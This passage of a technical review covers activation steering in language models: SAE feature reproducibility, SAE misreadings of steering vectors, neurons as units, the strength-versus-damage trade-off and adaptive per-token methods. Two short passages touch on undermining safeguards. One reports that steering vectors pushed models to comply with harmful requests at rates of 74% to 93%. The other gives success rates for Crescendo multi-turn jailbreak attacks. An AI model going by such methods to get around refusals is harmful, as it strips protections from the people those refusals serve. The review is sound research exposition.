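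The missing features may matter less than their number suggests. Ghosh and colleagues cite research finding that features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie within small subspaces that reappear across seeds. Two SAEs may therefore divide the same few dimensions into different features. If so, a combination of features in one SAE could reproduce the direction of a feature it lacks, though the researcher would still have to find that combination.

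Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether more data makes features more reproducible. They used the same matching method to compare each SAE with the one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well while sharing few features.

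SAEs trained on different amounts of data will provably learn the same features eventually, if training finds the best solution and only one set of features achieves it. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained on identical data, so a difference in data cannot explain why the SAEs learned different features. They attribute the differences to the many local optima in the SAE loss function, where training can settle.

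A feature's number, label and tested steering strength therefore apply only to one trained SAE. Anyone who retrains the SAE must find the feature again, and may not succeed. A claim that a concept steers well or badly through SAE features is stronger if it holds across SAEs trained with different seeds.

### Why an SAE misreads steering vectors

Researchers can also use an SAE to find out what an existing steering vector contains, by passing it through the encoder. Mayne and colleagues tested this on a contrastive vector for corrigibility, computed from 340 pairs of prompts at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They also encoded a vector of zeros. That vector contains no concepts, so any reading it gives must come from the constants in the SAE. These were the five highest readings for each vector:

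| Rank | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.04 (feature 4888) | 89.06 (feature 4888) |
| 2 | 36.34 (feature 15603) | 35.94 (feature 15603) |
| 3 | 22.64 (feature 12695) | 19.80 (feature 7589) |
| 4 | 18.89 (feature 7589) | 11.84 (feature 15471) |
| 5 | 11.35 (feature 2350) | 10.74 (feature 2350) |

Four of the five features are the same, with similar readings, so the list says almost nothing about corrigibility. The cause is that an SAE learns its constants from ordinary activations, which share a large common component $m$ whatever the text. If the rest of an activation is $s$, the encoder computes

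$$u_i = e_i\cdot m + e_i\cdot s + b_i$$

for feature $i$. Training adjusts $b_i$ so that it roughly cancels $e_i\cdot m$. For feature 4888, $e_i\cdot m$ is very negative, so $b_i$ is large and positive.

A contrastive vector is the difference between two activations, $(m+s^+)-(m+s^-)=s^+-s^-$, so it no longer contains $m$. The encoder still adds $b_i$, with nothing to cancel it, so it gives feature 4888 a high value. The vector is also much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the constants dominate even more. Scaling it up to a normal length does not solve the problem because $m$ is still missing.

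Sparse autoencoders also make errors because their feature activations cannot be negative. Of the features that were active on either type of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the wanted behaviour, so the steering vector should reduce them. Feature 14004, for example, was strongly active only on those prompts, but its activation for the steering vector was zero rather than negative.

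A reduction in one feature can also look like an increase in another. Features 14004 and 3517 have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so subtracting 5 units along feature 14004's direction adds 4.1 units along feature 3517's. The SAE therefore gave feature 3517 a positive reading, although that feature was rarely active on either type of prompt.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the resulting feature values. This way, the SAE receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. However, each pair contributes two reconstruction errors. Soo and colleagues' method, FGAA, also subtracts after encoding but keeps only the largest positive differences, so it loses the features that the behaviour suppresses.

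These errors make the SAE's description of a steering vector a poor guide to improving the vector, but they do not change the vector's effect when a researcher adds it to the model.

### Penalising large weights

If many dictionaries fit the activations about equally well, an extra training rule might make different seeds settle on similar ones. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a standard one, a penalty on the squared weights. For a TopK SAE, the loss becomes

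$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda_w\big(\|W_{\mathrm{enc}}\|^2+\|W_{\mathrm{dec}}\|^2\big),$$

where $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ contain all the encoder and decoder vectors. Their training procedure keeps every decoder vector at length one, so the decoder term is constant and the penalty only shrinks the encoder.

The SAEs had 16,384 features and were trained on the third layer of Pythia-70M, a model with about 70 million weights. With the penalty, the share of features that matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But this share counts only live features, whose encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.1. The penalty left only 1,699 live features in the SAE used for the steering test.

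For that test, the researchers drew 300 living features at random from an SAE trained with the penalty and 300 from one trained without it. A language model wrote a description of each feature. The researchers then added the feature's decoder vector at strength 5 while Pythia answered three prompts. GPT-5.1 compared the steered and unsteered texts on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant both texts were equally related to the described concept and 4 or 5 counted as a success.

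| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Features sampled | 300 | 300 |
| Features with a valid description | 300 | 185 |
| Steered texts judged | 900 | 555 |
| Successes | 57 (6.3%) | 72 (13.0%) |

The success rate doubled among features with a valid description. But the penalty also produced 115 features without one, which the researchers left out of the test. If all of these had failed, the rate with the penalty would have been 72 out of 900, or 8.0%. The 13.0% figure is the relevant one for someone who steers only with labelled features, but it does not show that the penalty doubles the steerability of a typical surviving feature.

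Jedryszek and Crook suggest that the penalty helps by removing redundant features that interfere with steering. But adding a decoder vector does not involve the SAE's other features, so removing them cannot reduce interference in the model. The benefit must come from which features survive or from the directions they learn. At the sparsity level used in the steering test, the surviving decoder vectors were no closer to orthogonal to one another than those in the ordinary SAE.

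Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would do largely as well, but they did not train one for comparison. Paulo and Belrose's results support this, because smaller dictionaries were more consistent across seeds even without a penalty. Having fewer features also leaves more concepts without one. If the success rates applied to all features with valid descriptions, the ordinary SAE would have about 1,000 features that steer successfully and the penalised one about 140.

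The penalty also raised the correlation between a feature's interpretability score and its steering success, but only from 0.06 to 0.14, which is still weak.

### The case for using neurons instead

Researchers turned to SAEs because the neurons in a model's MLP layers seemed impossible to interpret. Each neuron computes a number from the activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are poor units for human understanding because many respond to unrelated inputs. For instance, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

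In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread such examples and that most neurons in large models are already understandable. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that pointed flames and fox faces also activate it, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

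He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning branches out to related cases during training. His example, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last looks unrelated to the first and does not contain it, but "diy" connects them. Superposition, by contrast, would group concepts because they rarely occur together, whether or not they have anything in common.

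Cammarata's evidence from language models is an audit of Qwen3-32B, which he calls preliminary, that examines the positive and negative sides, or poles, of each neuron's activation. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools. When he used later architectural improvements without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. This shows that a network of that size need not have tangled neurons, but it doesn't show that the original network's neurons were clean.

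In 2023, Cammarata led an automated attempt at OpenAI to explain neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it succeeded for only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, while he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Improved tools and a looser standard may each account for part of this increase. thezvi warns against comparing the 1.7% directly with the 90% for Qwen.

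Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also objects mainly to this standard. IBTimes UK reports that he finds the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures to him. An ingenious person can find a common theme in almost any set of examples, so a description is convincing only if it also predicts when the neuron will be active on new text.

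In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. They evaluate descriptions by detection and simulation, among other methods, and include random directions as a baseline. The baseline matters because if random directions also looked meaningful by the same standard, the results would not show that neurons are special.

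Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme independently supports a narrower claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This test would not detect a neuron that adds different concepts on different occasions.

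In Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers could not guarantee a complete picture by understanding single neurons, because neurons with harmless meanings might have a harmful effect in combination. The same objection applies to SAE features, so it favours neither neurons nor features.

If Cammarata is right, SAEs lose their main justification, since there would be no need to untangle the network before studying it. Neurons would also avoid several of the defects above. Their output vectors account for everything an MLP layer adds except any constant term, so there is no reconstruction error, and every researcher who studies the same model finds the same neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap steered open models with neuron output vectors, which needed no extra training or labelled examples and worked about as well as trained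 methods. As detectors of harmful text, however, neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

However, using neurons would not remove the overlap between steering directions, because the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL share a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions. Steering with one neuron's output vector will still disturb others. Splitting may also remain a problem. Cammarata argues that larger models have narrower neurons, and that a broad concept such as deception probably consists of smaller parts. If so, steering deception would mean finding and combining many neurons.

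MLP neurons also don't cover what the attention layers add to the residual stream, which an SAE trained on that stream includes. Cammarata himself calls it highly speculative that neurons might be most of what interpretability needs. He concludes more modestly that they should at least be part of the toolkit.

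## How strength trades effect against damage

Whether a steering direction comes from contrasting examples, an SAE or a neuron, a researcher has to choose a strength high enough to change the text but low enough not to ruin it.

*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, steered with a feature for awareness of gender bias. The prompt was to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model wrote several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5, it wrote one ending with "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession. At strength 12, it wrote about men in elementary school teaching instead of completing the sentence.

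The quality of the text starts to fall before the wanted behaviour peaks. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried strengths from 1 to 20 for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For most behaviours, an automatic judge's rating of the behaviour rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while ratings for coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. The usable range can also be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with Qwen3.5-27B, all 313 answers passed a coherence threshold at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3, and only four at strength 5.

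### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives this pattern from a simplified language model. Each concept in the model is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. Each context contains tokens from a single concept, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. The model stores one vector for each context, and a matrix turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. Once trained, the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

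They steer with a difference-in-means vector. For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. Adding the vector at strength $\alpha$ raises the token's score by $\alpha M(z)$, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens. The steered probability after context $c$ is therefore

$$p_\alpha(z\mid c) = \frac{p(z\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z'\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}} .$$

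Suppose a hotel review so far reads "The room was small and", and only four words can come next. "Cosy" and "delightful" belong to the cheerful concept. The last row shows the increase in the model's average prediction loss on text that follows the original probabilities.

| Next word | $M$ | Strength 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark | −1 | 70% | 51% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| clean | 0 | 25% | 30% | 25% | 4% | 0% |
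| cosy | 2 | 4% | 13% | 29% | 33% | 7% |
| delightful | 3 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 61% | 93% |
| Both cheerful words | | 5% | 19% | 49% | 95% | 100% |
| Rise in loss | | 0 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 3.06 | 9.83 |

At strength 0.5, the cheerful words are almost four times as likely as before, but "dark" is still the most probable word. A program that always picks the most probable token would therefore write the same text as it would without steering. Weak steering can change the probabilities a good deal before the text changes.

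As steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens, including "clean" and "cosy", rises to a peak and then declines. A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the average $M$ of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average grows with the strength and exceeds the $M$ of one token after another. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it, so there is a range of strengths where the cheerful words dominate but the probability is still spread over several of them. Beyond that range, the token with the highest $M$ gets nearly all the probability. The total probability of the target concept never declines and follows an S-shaped curve.

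For small strengths, the rise in loss is approximately

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction loss, $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$, and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens that follow it. The loss grows with the square of the strength, while the gain in the target concept is at first proportional to the strength. In the hotel example, doubling the strength from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the gain in cheerful words from 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points and the loss from 0.003 to 0.014. A gentle push is therefore cheap for what it achieves.

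Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. They assume the model is perfectly trained, so any change to its predictions makes them worse. Their result does not rule out an improvement on a task where the unsteered model is often wrong.

The simplified model also leaves out normalisation, in which each part of a transformer rescales its input to a standard size. This keeps the contributions of later layers bounded however strong the push is. When the steering vector is added at every token and becomes much larger than everything else in the residual stream, the next-token scores depend on that vector alone, so even unrelated prompts get the same next-token probabilities. If these probabilities are also the same at every decoding step, always picking the most probable token will produce the same token each time. This fits the endless repetition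 that Templeton and colleagues saw with extreme clamps.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these results on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as expected. In all the models, the loss on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero strength, rose in both directions, and levelled off at large strengths.

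The S-shaped curve for whole concepts was less consistent, especially with steering in early layers. For "evil", one dip in the curve came from the judge, a language model that had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. The judge also accepted any word related to the concept, even in a meaningless text, so a text that repeats "happiness" could count as containing joy without being a joyful answer. This may explain why Bas and Novak's ratings fell at high strengths while this judge's ratings did not.

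The theory describes the shape of the curves but does not give the best strength for a particular model. When the researchers steered middle layers, the tokens that took over were generally not those with the highest $M$. The peaks also depend on the context, which supports varying the strength from prompt to prompt.

### The usable range in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early attempt to measure both the effect of feature steering and the damage it causes. The researchers took 29 features related to social bias and political views from the SAE that contained the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They added each feature's vector at every token of the question and the answer, with factors between −20 and 20. They measured damage with MMLU and PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions.

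Accuracy changed little at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range, which was about the same for all 29 features. The features came from one SAE at one layer, so a given factor may have moved the activations by similar amounts for each feature. The researchers estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, which could have hidden small losses within the range.

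Steering within the usable range still had side effects, which general knowledge tests would not have detected. Raising the feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ, a test of social bias, by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion made anti-abortion answers 50% more common. It also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9%.

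Some side effects were welcome. Setting a feature for multiple perspectives to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, while accuracy on BBQ stayed about the same. Prompts had side effects too. When the researchers used prompts to tell the model what to think about abortion, its share of anti-immigration answers varied between 16% and 51%. The model seems to associate these political views, so any method that changes one of them would cause some of this spillover.

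*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a later paper, adds to the concern about side effects by comparing how steering to reduce social bias affects pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypes as intended in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which an average score can hide.

### Strengthening refusal in Phi-3 Mini

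O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make a model safer by strengthening a feature for refusal. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They listed the features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, clamped these to 12, and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals on 250 sample requests.

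The table compares two clamp values against no steering and against a system prompt instruction to consider safety. WildGuard contains harmful and harmless requests, many of them disguised. Crescendo is an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns.

| | No steering | Clamp to 10 | Clamp to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
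| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Successful Crescendo attacks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering made the model refuse more often, but it didn't make it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The difference between its refusal rates for the two kinds of request was 52 percentage points without steering, 50 with a clamp of 10 and 28 with a clamp of 12.

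The losses on MMLU and GSM8K are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's answers to those tests. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than the others. To test whether refusal was a special case, the researchers also amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which could reduce accuracy even more. In one answer, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from the method of steering rather than a conflict between safety and ability.

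They found the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B. Clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful WildGuard requests from 59.8% to 80.0%, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.9% to 60.7%. However, they used only one SAE for each model, and they chose the Phi-3 Mini feature for its effect on refusal, without considering damage. Another feature or layer might have done less damage.

### Later tests of the trade-off

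Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found similar losses with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that selects several SAE features and their strengths from a description of the wanted behaviour. They tested 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or empathetic, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. GPT-4o mini rated behaviour and coherence on scales up to 5.

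| | 8B, no steering | 8B, Auto Steer | 70B, no steering | 70B, Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 2.78 | 3.34 | 3.09 | 3.57 |
| Coherence | 4.57 | 2.24 | 4.95 | 3.89 |
| Accuracy | 64.1% | 46.3% | 85.5% | 73.4% |

The larger model lost less accuracy. The damage also depended on how far the behaviour was from the model's usual answers. In the smaller model, accuracy stayed at 60.8% when Auto Steer made the answers concise, but fell to 32.2% when it made them humorous. Asking for a humorous answer did far less damage, so the style itself was not the main cause. Sprejer and colleagues tested the strengths that Auto Steer chose, so their results do not show how much accuracy a weaker edit would have preserved.

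Two other papers, both on refusal, report different results for SAE features. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that strengthening refusal with a difference-in-means direction preserved more capability than using SAE features, and that incoherent text from strong edits can mislead an automatic judge. *REINS* (2026), which suppresses features for harmful continuations while strengthening features for refusal, reports many more safe refusals with general abilities largely intact. If this result holds up, part of the damage in earlier experiments came from relying on the refusal feature alone.

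Researchers have also found that steering towards harmless aims can weaken a model's safety behaviour. Goyal and Daumé propose measuring this weakening separately from losses in fluency and general ability.

### Restoring the length and capping the push

Adaptive methods limit the damage by steering fewer tokens. Other methods restrict how the edit changes each activation.

The simplest step is to measure strength relative to the length, or norm, of the activations, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their emotion vectors. *Angular Steering* (2025) points out that this norm tends to grow from layer to layer, so a coefficient tuned for one layer may be far too large for an earlier one. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model between calm and stormy prose, uses strengths between 5% and 50% of the average norm in each of 28 layers. This makes the layers comparable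 but does not remove the trade-off. In that study, steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence declined as the strength rose.

Relative strengths also help in comparing vectors. Bas and Novak found that vectors computed from more examples tolerated higher coefficients, which they attribute to the greater stability of a large average. But the difference between the positive and negative means also shrank as they added examples. Unless they rescaled the vectors, the same coefficient then produced a smaller push, which would explain some of the extra tolerance.

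Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the steering vector is at right angles to it. A push of 5 turns the activation by 27 degrees and increases its length to 11.2. A push of 20 turns it by 63 degrees and increases its length to 22.4. A common repair keeps the new direction and restores the old length:

$$h' = \|h\|\,\frac{h+s\,v}{\|h+s\,v\|} .$$

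Restoring the activation's original length after steering helps because later layers normalise their input, so the vectors they add do not grow with the residual stream. If those layers together add a vector of length 10, it is as long as the original activation but less than half as long as the steered activation, whose length is 22.4. Without rescaling, the extra length therefore reduces the influence of everything the model computes afterwards. Rescaling cannot correct an excessive change in direction, though. As steering strength increases, the activation still ends up pointing along the steering vector, whatever the prompt was.

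*Angular Steering* rotates the activation by an angle that the researcher chooses. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) discusses a similar method, Spherical Steering, which gives every activation the same angle to the concept direction and keeps its length. Adding a steering vector gives the same result if the strength is set at each token to reach that angle and the original length is then restored. Rotation therefore differs from addition at a fixed strength in two ways, because it preserves the activation's length and adjusts the size of the push for each token. Better results from rotation do not by themselves show that preserving the length was the reason.

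Capping the strength helps avoid steering too far. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest strength at which the model still responds to the prompt and doesn't concentrate its predictions on a few tokens. They then look below that strength for the one that expresses the concept most without raising the loss past a set limit. Chalnev and colleagues use a similar limit to set the strengths of their vectors.

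Capping the steering strength prevents collapse, but there may still be no strength that is both effective and harmless. O'Brien and colleagues considered a clamp value of 10 the best balance for Phi-3 Mini, but even that lowered its MMLU score by about ten points.

### Editing only the most relevant dimensions

A steering vector usually changes every number in an activation, including those that have little to do with the behaviour. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, propose a method called AUSteer that changes at most 100 numbers in the whole model. Their argument starts from the way a weight matrix $W$ multiplies its input $x$:

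$$Wx = \sum_i x_i\,W_{:,i} .$$

Each number $x_i$ determines how much of the column $W_{:,i}$ enters the output. Different columns promote different tokens, so increasing all the numbers at once strengthens harmful columns along with helpful ones.

Feng and colleagues steered one attention head in Llama 2 7B Chat and tested the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.5% correctly. Steering all 128 dimensions of the head with the best existing method they tried raised accuracy to 73.7%. Steering dimension 84 alone raised it to 74.5%, while steering some other dimensions lowered it.

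AUSteer chooses dimensions by comparing pairs of correct and incorrect answers. For each dimension, it computes the share of pairs in which the activation is higher for the correct answer, $r^{+}$, and the share in which it is lower, $r^{-}$. It ranks dimensions by the larger share, so that layers with activations of different sizes can be compared. It then multiplies each selected activation by $1+\alpha r^{+}$ if it is usually higher for correct answers, and by $1-\alpha r^{-}$ otherwise. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $r^{+}=0.9$, an activation of 2 becomes 2.9.

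These are the average accuracies on three commonsense tests and two math tests. SADI is an earlier adaptive method that scales selected attention heads.

| | Llama 2 7B Chat | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.0% | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 58.5% | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| SADI | 59.5% | 82.1% | 80.8% |
| AUSteer in attention heads | 59.6% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
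| AUSteer in MLP layers | 61.3% | 84.0% | 81.5% |

Further tests on Gemma suggest that the choice of dimensions matters most. With randomly chosen dimensions, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.1%, close to that of the unsteered model. Choosing dimensions by the difference in activation instead of the counts gave 83.1%. Replacing the scaling with a fixed vector gave 82.1%, so adapting the edit to the current activation also helped.

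AUSteer's scaling rule can move negative activations in the wrong direction. Suppose an activation is typically −1 for correct answers and −3 for incorrect ones. Because it is higher for correct answers, AUSteer multiplies it by a factor above 1. With the settings above, −1 becomes −1.45, which is closer to the value for incorrect answers.

These accuracies also come from the tasks that AUSteer was set up to improve. They show that editing a few well-chosen dimensions can be enough, but they don't measure the loss on unrelated tasks, which O'Brien and colleagues did measure. Editing fewer dimensions also does not necessarily disturb the model less, since a large change to 100 numbers can move an activation further than a small change to 4,096.

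## Deciding at each token whether and how strongly to steer

AUSteer limits the damage by editing few dimensions, but it edits them at every token. Other methods skip some tokens or steer them less. They differ mainly in whether they respond to the model's predictions, its activations, a trigger such as an insult, or how well recent tokens matched the target.

### Which tokens a constant push disturbs

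Models that answer questions about images sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. Researchers try to prevent such hallucinations by steering the models to rely more on the image, usually with one vector at constant strength. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, examined which tokens need this. They fixed an answer $y$ and measured how much the image changed the log-probability of each token:

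$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid \text{image}, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{no image}, y_{<t}) .$$

In "The umbrella is red", for example, the image might raise the probability of "red" from 5% to 80%, which gives $\Delta_t = 2.77$, but that of "is" only from 90% to 92%, which gives 0.02. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most tokens had a $\Delta_t$ near zero, and a small share of tokens accounted for much of the total.

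Which tokens depend on the image affects both the direction and the timing of steering. If only a tenth of the tokens depend on the image, averaging the activation difference over all tokens shrinks the useful signal to a tenth. Scaling the average back up also scales up the noise. Under a simple model, Zhang and colleagues show that the estimation error is then about ten times what it would be with only the relevant tokens.

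One experiment tested timing by applying the same steering direction to a fixed answer in two ways. Constant steering changed the probabilities of many words that were correct or unrelated to the image. Steering strongly only at hallucinated words and words for objects left the rest of the answer mostly undisturbed. But this second schedule relied on human annotations of the answer, which aren't available while a model is writing, so it shows what good timing could achieve if a method could find the right tokens by itself.

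### Setting the strength from the model's predictions

In the practical version of their method, Zhang and colleagues compare the model's next-token predictions with and without the image at each decoding step, and steer more strongly when the predictions differ more. They smooth the steering strength over time and cap it. They report fewer hallucinations than earlier steering methods on several benchmarks. Because the method also computes its steering direction from image-dependent tokens, that gain combines the effects of direction and timing.

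Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, had used a similar comparison for text. Their method measures how much strong steering would change the next-token probabilities at each step. If the change is very small, the text probably already has the desired property and needs no steering at that step.

They run the model without steering and again at strength 2. From each prediction they take the most likely tokens, just enough to reach a total probability of, say, 50%. They pool the two sets and rescale both predictions to cover only those tokens. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the results, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, with a cap of 2:

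$$a_t = \min\Big(\sum_{w} p^{0}_t(w)\,\log\frac{p^{0}_t(w)}{p^{2}_t(w)},\; 2\Big).$$

Here $p^0_t$ is the rescaled prediction without steering and $p^2_t$ is the one at strength 2. Suppose someone asks in English for two types of desert biome and steers the model to answer in Italian. At the first step, the unsteered prediction might be 95% "Two" and 5% "Due", and the steered prediction 5% "Two" and 95% "Due". The divergence is 2.65, so the strength is 2. Once the answer reads "Due tipi di", both predictions may give "biomi" more than half the probability. The pool then contains only that token, so the divergence is zero and the method does not steer.

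The steering direction also changes from token to token. For each position in the answer, Scalena and colleagues compute a separate mean difference between prompts whose four worked examples have the wanted property and prompts whose examples lack it. All the schedules they compared use the same series of directions, so they differ only in steering strength.

They tested the method on Mistral 7B with two target properties at once, a language (Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese) and either unsafe or informal content. In most cases, it gave the best balance between the two properties and fluency, even though they had tuned the strength of the other schedules for each property. When given worked examples in the prompt, the model used the right language but mostly ignored the second property. The computed strength usually fell sharply after a few tokens, which for language meant once the model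 had written a few complete words of Italian or French.

The formula measures how much steering would change the prediction, but not whether the change is an improvement. If strength 2 turns the text into nonsense at some step, the divergence is large and the method steers at its maximum strength. The method also takes a lot of compute because, as written, each decoding step needs one run without steering and one at strength 2 for every property, followed by a run at the chosen strengths. Scalena and colleagues tested only one model and judged the results with classifiers and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

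### Feedback across layers and over time

Engineers often use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller to decide how strongly to correct a system. A heater whose power is proportional to the gap between the actual and target temperatures never quite reaches the target, because at the target it would switch off while the room keeps losing heat. An integral term fixes this by adding up past gaps, so the power keeps rising while the gap persists. This can overshoot the target, so a derivative term limits the overshoot by reducing power when the gap closes quickly.

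Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this idea to steering. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between the mean activations of wanted and unwanted examples at layer $k$, measured after steering the earlier layers. An ordinary difference-in-means vector is proportional to $\delta_k$. Their method, PID Steering, adds

$$u_k = K_P\,\delta_k + K_I\sum_{j<k}\delta_j + K_D\,(\delta_k-\delta_{k-1}) .$$

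Suppose the gap along one direction is 4, 3 and 2 units at three successive layers, and the three coefficients are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The push at the third layer is then $2 + 0.7 - 0.05 = 2.65$ units, compared with 2 from the first term alone.

PID Steering uses a controller that treats layers as time steps to find better static vectors. The researchers compute every $\delta_k$ from training examples before the model writes anything, so each layer gets one vector and adds it at every token. The method therefore does not respond to the text the model is writing, although people often group it with adaptive methods.

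PID Steering reduced the share of Gemma 2 2B's continuations that a classifier labeled toxic from 4.17% to 0.51%, compared with 0.68% for an earlier method that also works layer by layer. In Llama 3 8B, it reduced the share from 5.80% to 0.72%, compared with 1.21% for the earlier method. The gains over the earlier method are about as large as the spread between individual runs. Nguyen and colleagues also used their vectors to make models comply with harmful requests. The success rate rose from 90.4% with ordinary difference-in-means vectors to 92.7% in Qwen2.5 14B, and from 74.0% to 79.8% in Gemma 2 27B.

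A PID controller can also run over time, as *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each time step, the controller measures how far the robot's behaviour is from the target and computes one number that sets the strength for all the chosen neurons. The derivative term matters more here than in text because abrupt changes in strength can make the robot's movements oscillate. The researchers keep the strength between 0 and 20 because stronger edits made the robot worse at its task.

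### Acting on a trigger

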